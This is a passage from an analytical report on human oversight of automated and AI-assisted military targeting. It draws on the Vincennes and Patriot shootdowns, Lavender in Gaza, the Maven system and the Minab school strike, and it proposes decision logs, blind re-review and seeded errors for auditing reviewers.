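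The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified, and the public summary gives neither the time available to the crew that shot down White nor the battery's operating mode. The summary does say that Patriot's operation during the war was generally "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but the war was very different, with nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in 30 days.

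Because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a rare error mattered. Two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but they made up two of the eleven targets in the board's summary. The other nine were enemy missiles. A crew that saw a threat on its screen therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the rate of one in 20,000 suggests.

The board recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control of the system's major actions, along with new software, displays and training. It also wanted reliable transponders, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better sharing of information between air-defence units. The board was "puzzled" that the transponder problem, familiar from many training exercises, had never attracted enough support to get fixed.

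The recommendations in the British summary are mostly about the aircraft and airspace. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the findings added a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The board could seek changes to Patriot itself only by sending its report to the Americans and asking British liaison officers to follow up.

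### Which conditions failed

The five conditions for a real veto help separate the causes.

| Condition | Vincennes | Patriot battery that hit the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | On the consoles, but altitude was missing from the captain's large screens | Incomplete, with no wider air picture and some transponder codes missing |
| Enough time | Enough to check the altitude, probably not to identify the aircraft | About one minute; waiting would probably have corrected the label |
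| Able to recognise the error | Failed | Failed; little training on false alarms |
| Free to refuse | Yes; the captain had already held fire once | Doubtful; doctrine favoured firing early |
| Refusal stops the attack | Yes, until launch | Yes, until launch |

Both weapons had a human in the loop at the moment of firing, and a decision not to launch would have saved the aircraft each time. An inspector who tested only the firing controls would therefore have passed both systems.

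The operators also had less control in practice than their official role implied. Crowe described identification as "a matter for human judgment", but Rogers was directing a gun battle and had to judge from a spoken summary of data he hadn't seen. He had also reorganised his staff so that his most trusted air-defence officer advised him directly. Fogarty found that this left the ship's air-defence coordinator acting largely as a console operator, while the trusted officer had to handle radio traffic as well as assess the aircraft. The Patriot crew made the launch decision, but based it on a symbol that they had learned to trust and had few means of checking.

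The Vincennes and Patriot crews both needed a second piece of evidence that didn't come from the same source as the first. On the Vincennes, that evidence was the altitude shown on a nearby console, so a rule that someone must read it aloud before launch might have been enough. The Patriot crew needed a connection to the rest of the air-defence network, and vigilance could not have made up for its absence. Neither more nor less trust in machines would have been right for both crews, because following the main system's altitude data might have saved the airliner, but more trust would have been wrong for the Patriot crew.

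### Air defence and the accepted standard of control

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, their 2021 study of air-defence systems, that decades of ordinary use have lowered the standard of human control that states accept. The study covers Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

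*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports that designers automated more of air defence from the 1960s because people seemed too slow to deal with low-flying anti-ship missiles. The French Crotale system, for example, automates detection and tracking decisions and gives its operator limited time to override its choice of sensor. Drawing on CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Bode describes how operators changed from active controllers to passive supervisors. They may have little to do for long periods and then only seconds to act, using a system too complex to follow easily. About 89 states now operate air-defence systems, and in Bode's view their practices have created an unwritten standard in which a person's formal presence can count as control.

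One objection is that air defence is a special case. An army can accept a few seconds of supervision for a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea without accepting it for bombing buildings.

There is a good argument for limited supervision of a defensive gun on the open sea, but the two accidents happened in airspace shared with civilian or friendly aircraft. Commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and Fogarty found that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean. The Patriot batteries used procedures suited to a heavy missile attack, although the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Even a defensive weapon can end up in complicated surroundings. If a government justifies limited supervision by saying that a system works only in narrow conditions, it should write those conditions down and stop using the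 system with limited supervision when they no longer hold.

The evidence on whether states accepted the lower standard is mixed. Fogarty and both reviewers concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer for passing on information he hadn't checked, but the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. These outcomes fit Bode and Watts's argument, as does Directive 3000.09, which exempts many supervised defences from senior review. But the Defense Science Board responded to the Patriot accidents by asking for more human control, so at least some officials thought the existing practice needed correcting.

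### What inquiries leave out

An inquiry begins because something went wrong, so it can't show how often vetoes succeed. If Patriot software misclassified only two friendly aircraft in the whole war, the crews' veto failed every time. If it misclassified 200 and the crews held fire on 198, the veto worked 99 percent of the time. Either figure is consistent with two aircraft shot down, and choosing between them would require a count of the alarms on which crews did not fire. Bode and Watts's five cases likewise can show how human control fails, but not how often it does.

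Testimony is less reliable than recorded data, even when witnesses agree. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report of a descent, though perhaps not independently. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of launch, and the ship's report repeated that figure. But the airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's report, which contradicted all three.

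Fogarty was a senior officer in the command responsible for the operation, and Crowe later reviewed a report that corrected his own statements. This doesn't make the findings false, and the tapes forced some embarrassing corrections, but outside investigators might have judged the crew's conduct differently. The tapes also don't show what Captain Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their consoles, so they can't establish whether Rogers ever called up the airliner's altitude.

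Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was, because a reader of the timeline knows that track 4131 was an airliner and can follow it without interruption. Rogers was also dealing with two groups of gunboats, a jammed gun, a helicopter that had come under fire and an Iranian patrol aircraft, while his ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell onto the floor.

Investigators could reduce this bias by replaying the recorded data to other crews who don't know how the event ended. The Navy had much of the equipment for this in 1988, when Crowe and the defence secretary watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the Aegis control room. If 30 of 40 qualified crews also fired at a disguised version of Flight 655, replacing one officer would do little to prevent another accident. If only two fired, investigators would have good reason to look more closely at the original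 crew and its training.

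## What reports from recent wars show

Investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot accidents could compare recorded data with what the crews remembered. No army has published anything similar about AI-supported targeting in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran. The public record consists mostly of statements from anonymous officers, manufacturers and official spokespeople. These people can reveal practices that no policy document mentions, but how far to trust them depends on what each of them could see and whether any record could prove them wrong.

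### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about human review in a recent war comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who approved targets from Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. The officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and having "zero added-value as a human". The magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published this account in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed officers. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, repeats the quotation and the figure of 37,000 people whom Lavender had marked at one stage. It relies on the same testimony, so it doesn't independently confirm the officer's account.

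The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts less than it seems to with the officer's account, which described daily practice rather than the rules. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the orders that told officers what to check and the times at which they opened and approved each file, neither of which is public.

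Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so the number of targets doesn't by itself explain why the checks were so short. The officer may have had other duties, a commander may have wanted quick answers, or the files may have contained nothing worth examining for longer.

A 20-second final check may be adequate if the names have already been reviewed carefully. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and that an officer spends 20 seconds on each name before approving it. If an analyst has already spent an hour on each name and removed 90 of the wrong ones, and the officer catches one more, 9 wrong names are approved. If nobody has reviewed the names before and the officer catches 10, 90 are approved. The value of the check also depends on what the officer looks for. According to +972, officers mostly used the time to confirm that the target was a man. Twenty seconds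 may be plenty for that, but the check can't reveal that Lavender has marked the wrong man.

Commanders had also accepted some errors in advance. The officers told +972 that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 percent of them correct and then approved wide use of the list. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. The officers also said that the length of the list depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a member. A lower threshold presumably added more doubtful names.

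Later reporting concentrated on another threshold, the number of civilian deaths that officers could risk in a strike. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had kept to the law. Under such an order, an officer could spend an hour on a file, identify the fighter correctly and still approve a strike that killed his family. Longer checks would protect people whom the software had misidentified, but not the relatives and neighbours of actual fighters. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a congressional commission in September 2026 that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that people have set, according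 to Military Times.

The thresholds should be easier to verify than the 20 seconds, because an order or a sample audit leaves a document that a court could demand.

### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, pilots fly small explosive drones by video link, and jamming near the target often cuts the link just before impact. Manufacturers have responded by adding terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link drops. Enemy jamming can therefore prevent the pilot from calling off the attack.

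Suppose, using invented figures, that the pilot marks a truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 20 metres per second. The drone will hit the truck in 25 seconds, and with a working link the pilot can break off the attack for nearly all of that time. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the truck, the pilot has only 10 seconds after marking it, and nobody can stop the drone in the last 15. The pilot can't know beforehand where the link will fail, so marking the target is the last veto point the pilot can count on. If the pilot leaves checking the target until after marking it, the link may fail first.

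The time without control is short compared with the hours that a loitering munition can circle, but the risk depends on the location. If civilian vehicles pass at random, the chance that one appears within 25 seconds is about 0.7 percent on a road that averages one vehicle an hour and 34 percent on a road that averages one a minute.

The pilot has chosen the target, so American rules would treat such a drone as semi-autonomous as long as it attacks that target. If it loses the truck behind smoke and locks on to a similar shape, no person has chosen what it hits. Testers could check for this by hiding the marked truck and driving another one into view. They could also cut the link to see whether the drone continues or abandons the attack, since an army can choose either response.

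There is little evidence from actual attacks. Much of what outsiders know comes from companies such as Aero Center, whose director, Ihor Matviyuk, told Military Times about its semi-autonomous drones at the front. Manufacturers understand the guidance systems but have a financial interest in promoting them. The pilot's recording ends when the link is lost, so it doesn't show the seconds when nobody was in control, and the explosion usually destroys anything stored on board. Footage from a second drone overhead may be the only record of those seconds.

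### Maven and the pace of the war with Iran

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can list possible targets by type, rank them, and suggest which unit should attack and with what weapon. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which later had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

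Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. military operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, said publicly in March 2026 that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. People involved in the Pentagon's later inquiry said that Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

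The published figures measure different things, and none measures how long a person spent on each target. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The head of the agency that runs part of the Maven programme had earlier spoken of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, a claim about capacity. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure doesn't show how many were attacked.

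Many of the first day's targets may have gone through years of review. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that fixed sites normally come from lists that the military has built over decades, with lawyers checking them. Reviewers then look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A commander who approves such a target quickly may be relying on this earlier work, which may or may not have been sound.

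### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

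The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years late. People reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

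By October 2026 the Pentagon had published none of its findings on the strike on an Iranian school. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. That month, Hegseth's advisers told some staff they planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

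Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous sources, and there are fewer of them than a reader would expect from the number of articles. The Straits Times and the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* both credit Bloomberg News for findings that match the Los Angeles Times account, so the three articles probably rest on one set of interviews. The claim that commanders ignored warnings comes from three sources who spoke to CNN.

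| Check that might have stopped the strike | What people report | Who says so | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the target database | The analyst's 2019 note never reached it | Unnamed officials, in the Los Angeles Times | The note and the database's edit history |
| Warnings to re-verify old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" | CNN's sources, in Cohen | A log of who saw and dismissed each warning |
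| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence | Unclear whether anyone began it | The Decoder, summarising another report | A vetting request for the site |
| Review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Usual practice, with no details for Minab | Former officials, in Albergotti | The reviewer's notes and the images used |
| Civilian-harm review, customary but not mandatory | No specialist looked at the site | Officials involved in the inquiry, in the Los Angeles Times | The specialists' list of cases |

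Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Even so, the officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

The warnings may be the most important item in the table. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that they were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets. If that is right, someone had the information and the authority to hold the strike back. How blameworthy the decision was depends partly on how many targets carried the same warning, which nobody has reported. Suppose comparing old and new images takes an hour per target and 20 analysts are available. Thirty flagged targets would take them an hour and a half, but 900 would take 45 hours and delay the opening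 attack by nearly two days.

According to Cohen, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but commanders also had not ordered this review by early July. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources said that both could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had shared the investigators' findings with only a handful of officers. If so, people still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from the mistake.

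In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need to convict. The duty to verify a target is the same whether an analyst or a program proposed it.

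### What part AI played

Most early accounts suggested that the software was not at fault. Klare reports that unnamed officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and keep the target lists. Around the same time, Defense One (2026) argued that the strike showed Maven moving faster than people could validate its steps. That claim went beyond the evidence, since the wrong entry was years old and reviewers had missed it even before the rush.

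The September account is closer to the inquiry and gives AI a larger role. Officials with direct involvement told the Los Angeles Times that the site entered Maven with its old military classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. They said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the system, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but they didn't know where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

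These accounts are compatible. People entered the wrong classification and failed to correct it, Maven helped turn it into a recommendation, and some of those who might have checked it thought the software already had. No public evidence shows that AI misidentified the school as a military building from images, or that it ordered the strike. It is unclear whether the site would have been a first-day target without Maven, since a Revolutionary Guard naval compound was high on Central Command's list anyway. One way to find out would be to give planners the same database and orders, but not Maven, and see whether they choose the site.

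The claim of over-reliance is plausible, but it rests on anonymous interviews, and everyone involved has an interest in avoiding blame. An officer who approved the target has reason to blame the software for missing the mistake, while Palantir has reason to say the software was never meant to catch it. Training materials and contracts could show what the staff had been told to expect the software to do.

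The kind of mistake also depends on whether the staff who relied on Maven saw the warnings that CNN's sources described. A commander who saw a warning and went ahead wasn't deferring to a machine. An analyst who took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was current made an error of omission, which the main experiments on military AI didn't measure. Different people may have made these two mistakes.

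More software might have prevented the strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. He also reports that even Iranian business listings included the school. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has caught some anomalies. An independent tester could run the February target list through it, with the Minab entry as it stood then. But if staff wrongly assumed that the old version checked for outdated data, they may trust the new one even more, including in cases it misses.

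### Strikes that the Pentagon cannot trace

The American military could not say whether AI had been involved in an earlier strike. On the night of 2 February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that computer vision had helped find targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

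When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. That admission was only about matching one strike to one public statement, so Hehir overstates it when she writes that the department found it impossible to determine whether AI was used in strikes that killed civilians. Still, the admission undermines the first answer, because nobody can rule out AI use in a strike without knowing whether it was one of those in which officials had said they used AI.

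American assessments of civilian harm generally seem to leave out the technology used to choose targets. Airwars has read hundreds of them and found none that explored it. Without that information, the Pentagon can't compare how often strikes go wrong with and without AI, or answer critics who say AI makes strikes worse.

The office that might have collected such data was already in decline. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, which set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, and a database on civilian harm was due to start operating that October. Two senior officials then proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department cut staff and ended the database's funding anyway. The inspector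 general asked for a plan to ensure that the department obeys the law on civilian casualties, but the under secretary for policy disagreed that it needed one.

The review covers how the department carried out the plan up to September 2025, five months before Minab, so it can't show that the cuts caused the strike. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

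Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, according to a later article in The Intercept (2026). Cooper's figure therefore mainly reflects how few cases anyone was investigating, and is very weak evidence of how often American strikes went wrong.

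The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, the congressional commission at which Feldstein spoke, heard proposals for filling the gap. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wanted the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to state whether AI had contributed to each incident. Feldstein wanted reviews after operations to compare what AI-assisted systems had identified with what was actually there. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that some systems may be difficult to audit afterwards. If so, the Pentagon might sometimes be unable to determine whether AI had contributed, as Klasing's proposal would require. Most of the testimony came from researchers and advocates, so it is better evidence of what outsiders can't find out than of how officers review targets.

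The hearing opened with an example from Kirkuk in 2004, where two men were firing a machine gun from a car. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A reviewer with a satellite image and a label would not have seen that panic, however much time they had.

### Why officers at war may differ from officers in experiments

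The Lavender officer's account is hard to reconcile with the experiment on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI. Shereshevsky, who helped run the experiment, complains that scholars repeat the claim that officers rubber-stamp AI recommendations without testing it. His criticism is fair, because the six officers who chose to speak to journalists may not be typical, and an officer who checked every file carefully had less reason to come forward. But the experiment left out several factors that could make a reluctant reviewer compliant.

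Participants knew whether the information came from AI or from human analysts. But a planner using Maven sees a single picture that combines more than 150 sources. The Minab entry was an old human judgement that appeared inside an AI system, so a planner might not have thought to doubt it, whether they distrusted AI or trusted human analysts.

They also had no quota to meet and no deadline for starting a war. In the Minab case, officials described an order for an overwhelming first strike that compressed the schedule, and CNN's sources said that commanders put speed before the warnings. Hehir mentions targeting software that rewards units for hits with points they can exchange for equipment. She doesn't name a country, but Ukraine runs a similar scheme, in which units submit video of their hits. Such a reward gives a drone crew a reason to attack when in doubt. No public study shows how often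 crews do so because of the reward, but the videos could be a starting point for one.

Even reviewers who distrust AI may approve more wrong attacks if it produces far more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 10 percent of the human targets are wrong and reviewers approve 90 percent of those, there are 9 wrong attacks a year. If only 5 percent of the AI's targets are wrong and suspicious reviewers approve just half of those, there are still about 456 wrong attacks a year.

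Shereshevsky himself worries about strikes on correctly identified targets. An army that can't find every lawful target has to leave some alone. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit, so destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies would have bombed as widely without the software. One remedy the two propose is to allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets.

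The effect of pressure would be easier to test. Researchers could repeat the Israeli experiment and give a random half of the participants a quota and an impatient commander. If those participants are still averse to AI, the Lavender officer's experience probably had another cause, such as an order to accept the list. If they are not, the original result applies only when soldiers aren't being hurried.

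## Records and live checks during operations

An army can find out how its officers treat a machine's advice under pressure without waiting for researchers, because the software they work with can record what they see and do. Such records could also test public assurances. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". A log that held only the approver's name and the time of approval would support that claim even if the approver had looked at nothing.

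### What a log has to hold

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know what the person could have seen, what the person did and what happened next. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Version 4.2, with the target database as of 06:00 | An update may have changed the kinds of mistake the software makes |
| Inputs shown | A 2019 satellite image and two intercepted calls | The evidence for refusing may or may not have been on the screen |
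| Recommendation and stated confidence | "Headquarters, 91 percent" | The wording may have influenced the reviewer |
| What the person opened | The image, but neither call | Overlooking evidence and misreading it need different remedies |
| Times | Shown 10:02:10, opened 10:04:30, approved 10:05:05 | Investigators can compare them with the decision window |
| Choice | Approved by the duty targeting officer | A named person made the decision |
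| Reason | "Antennas on the roof" | Someone else can look for the antennas |
| Effect | Launch at 10:31, impact at 10:43 | A refusal may have come too late or failed to stop the attack |

The log should keep a copy of the image and text on the screen rather than a link to a database entry, because the entry may change. If someone had corrected the entry for the Minab school the day after the strike, a link would show investigators a school where the planners had seen a naval building. The clocks on all the computers involved need to be synchronized. If they differ by ten seconds, a refusal that came too late may appear to have been in time. Operators should have to record a reason for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving isn't quicker than refusing.

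With a human on the loop, the crucial decision may be one in which the supervisor did nothing, so the log needs to preserve the whole display, including objects the software never flagged. For a language-model agent, the log should include the searches the agent ran and the reports it did not open. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve reasoning traces, the text a model writes before answering. A trace shows what an officer could have read, but it may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

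Even an excellent log is of little use for strikes that bypass it. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) discusses New York Times reports on American air strikes against the Islamic State. The article calls it especially disturbing that forces routinely circumvented the targeting process, and recommends audits after strikes as a deterrent. An auditor could start from the list of munitions fired and look for a decision record for each one.

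Records can also be incomplete because no one checks the data that go into them. The Pentagon's inspector general audited Advana, a platform that collects data from across the department, and found no checks to ensure that incoming data were accurate and complete. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that the office running Advana had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements. Advana isn't a targeting system, but a decision log that draws on many systems could have similar gaps. Maven may be less prone to them. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, whom Lyngaas quotes, said that people used to move detections by hand in eight or nine systems, and that Maven now puts them into one workflow. This could allow Maven to keep a single record, although public accounts don't describe what it stores about its reviewers.

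### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest figure to take from a log. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong. Suppose a reviewer refuses 24 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, which makes 119 refusals and an override rate of 11.9 percent. A second reviewer who never reads the files and refuses 11.9 percent of them at random has the same override rate but stops only about 6 of the wrong attacks.

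| Reviewer | Wrong attacks stopped | Right recommendations refused | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 24 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 11.9% |
| Refuses at random | About 6 of 50 | About 113 of 950 | 11.9% |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 5% |

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If a software update cut the number of wrong recommendations from 50 to 10, the first reviewer would stop about 5 of them and reject 99 correct ones. The override rate would fall to 10.4 percent, and a commander might suspect complacency even though the reviewer was working as before.

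The refusal rate can still flag a possible problem. If the software assigns cases at random, and nine reviewers each refuse about 12 in 100 while a tenth has refused none in 200, chance is not a plausible explanation. If a panel then re-examined the refusals, it would find that 24 of 119 were justified for the reviewer who reads the files, but only 6 of 119 for the one who refuses at random.

### What review times can reveal

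Two reviewers can also both average two minutes per case and do very different work. One spends 30 seconds on each of 80 simple cases and 8 minutes on each of 20 doubtful ones. The other leaves every file open for two minutes while answering emails.

The length of a review is an unreliable measure of how carefully an officer considered a target. An officer may spend eight minutes of a nine-minute review on an unrelated phone call. Another may approve a target in 15 seconds because they studied the building that morning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed. An investigator can check for that earlier study by looking for a previous visit to the same file, but the Berlin experiments showed that someone can open a file without absorbing its contents.

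Recorded times are better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. If a video lasts 40 seconds and the only person who opened it closed it after 12, nobody watched it to the end. Times can also show when officers are under pressure. If they take four minutes per case when five cases are waiting but 40 seconds when thirty are waiting, they are probably cutting their reviews short to clear the queue.

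### A second team that doesn't know the first verdict

A second team can check decisions more directly by re-examining a random sample of recommendations without seeing the first verdict. The sample should include refused targets, because a team that received only approved ones would already know the verdict. The team also needs evidence from outside the original file, so that one outdated database entry can't cause the same error in both reviews.

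The reviewer who stopped 24 wrong attacks also approved 881 attacks, 26 of which were wrong. If a second team re-examined 100 of those approvals and recognised every error, it would find about 3 on average, with a 4 percent chance of finding none. A sample of this size would probably show that errors are getting through, but would give only a rough estimate of how many.

The second team will miss some errors too. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch, and their method, capture–recapture, works here as well. Suppose the second team reviews all 1,000 recommendations, and a panel then settles every case that either team refused. The first reviewer found 24 errors, the second team found 35, and 17 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 17 of the first reviewer's 24. If it found the same share of all errors, the total is:

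24 × 35 / 17 ≈ 49

The two lists together contain 42 different errors, and about 7 more escaped both teams, for an estimated total of 49. This estimate assumes that the teams miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. With 22 errors on both lists, the estimated total would be 38, well below the real 50.

The second review can take place before a strike on a fixed building and prevent a mistake, but for a moving vehicle it will usually have to come after the strike, when it can only improve later decisions.

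### False threats in airport X-ray images

Armies that want to measure how reviewers respond to rare errors can learn from airports, where screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that detection falls when targets appear in about 2 percent of images instead of 50 percent. People look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that no target is there.

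Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was an inserted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 insertions of false threats, seen by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The system aimed to insert one in 2.9 percent of bags. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than luck. About 100 insertions per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which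 took 214 insertions on average.

Scores on false threats also predicted how well screeners did against real ones. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to smuggle actual guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79 percent. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on false threats had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90 percent on false threats won't necessarily find 90 percent of real bombs.

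One reason may be that some false images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 of them. After adjusting for how the images were chosen, the study found that 34 percent had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to have only a small effect on scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners and estimated that removing one common flaw, items lying at odd angles, would raise the miss rate from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

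Airports have also used false threats to study fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on aviation security, describes a study in which the detection rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes under high workload and then declined at an increasing rate. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. An army could use seeded errors to decide how long a targeting officer should work without a break.

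The airport data have two weaknesses that an army would need to avoid. The system that Buser and colleagues studied couldn't provide a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject harmless bags for breaking the rules on liquids. A targeting log that recorded the reason for each refusal would solve this. The second weakness is that scores rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. The airport data are therefore better evidence that seeded errors can measure performance than that they improve it.

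### Seeding errors into real targeting work

Suppose an officer reviews 80 recommendations a shift and the software adds seeded errors at a rate of 3 percent. The officer would see about 2.4 seeded errors a shift and need about 42 shifts to see 100. A unit of ten officers would together see 100 in just over four shifts. Commanders could therefore roughly estimate the unit's catch rate within a week, but would have to wait months for a fair score for any one officer.

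A false target seeded to test reviewers could kill someone if it reached a weapon, whereas a false bomb in a suitcase image delays an airport by a minute. The seeded target should therefore exist only in the review software, and a separate gate in front of the weapon should reject it even if every reviewer approves it. The software should also withdraw it as soon as the officer decides, before anyone telephones a drone crew about it. If an army can't build and test such a gate, it should use seeded errors only in drills. Ships' defences should also use them only in drills, because a false track could distract the crew from a real missile.

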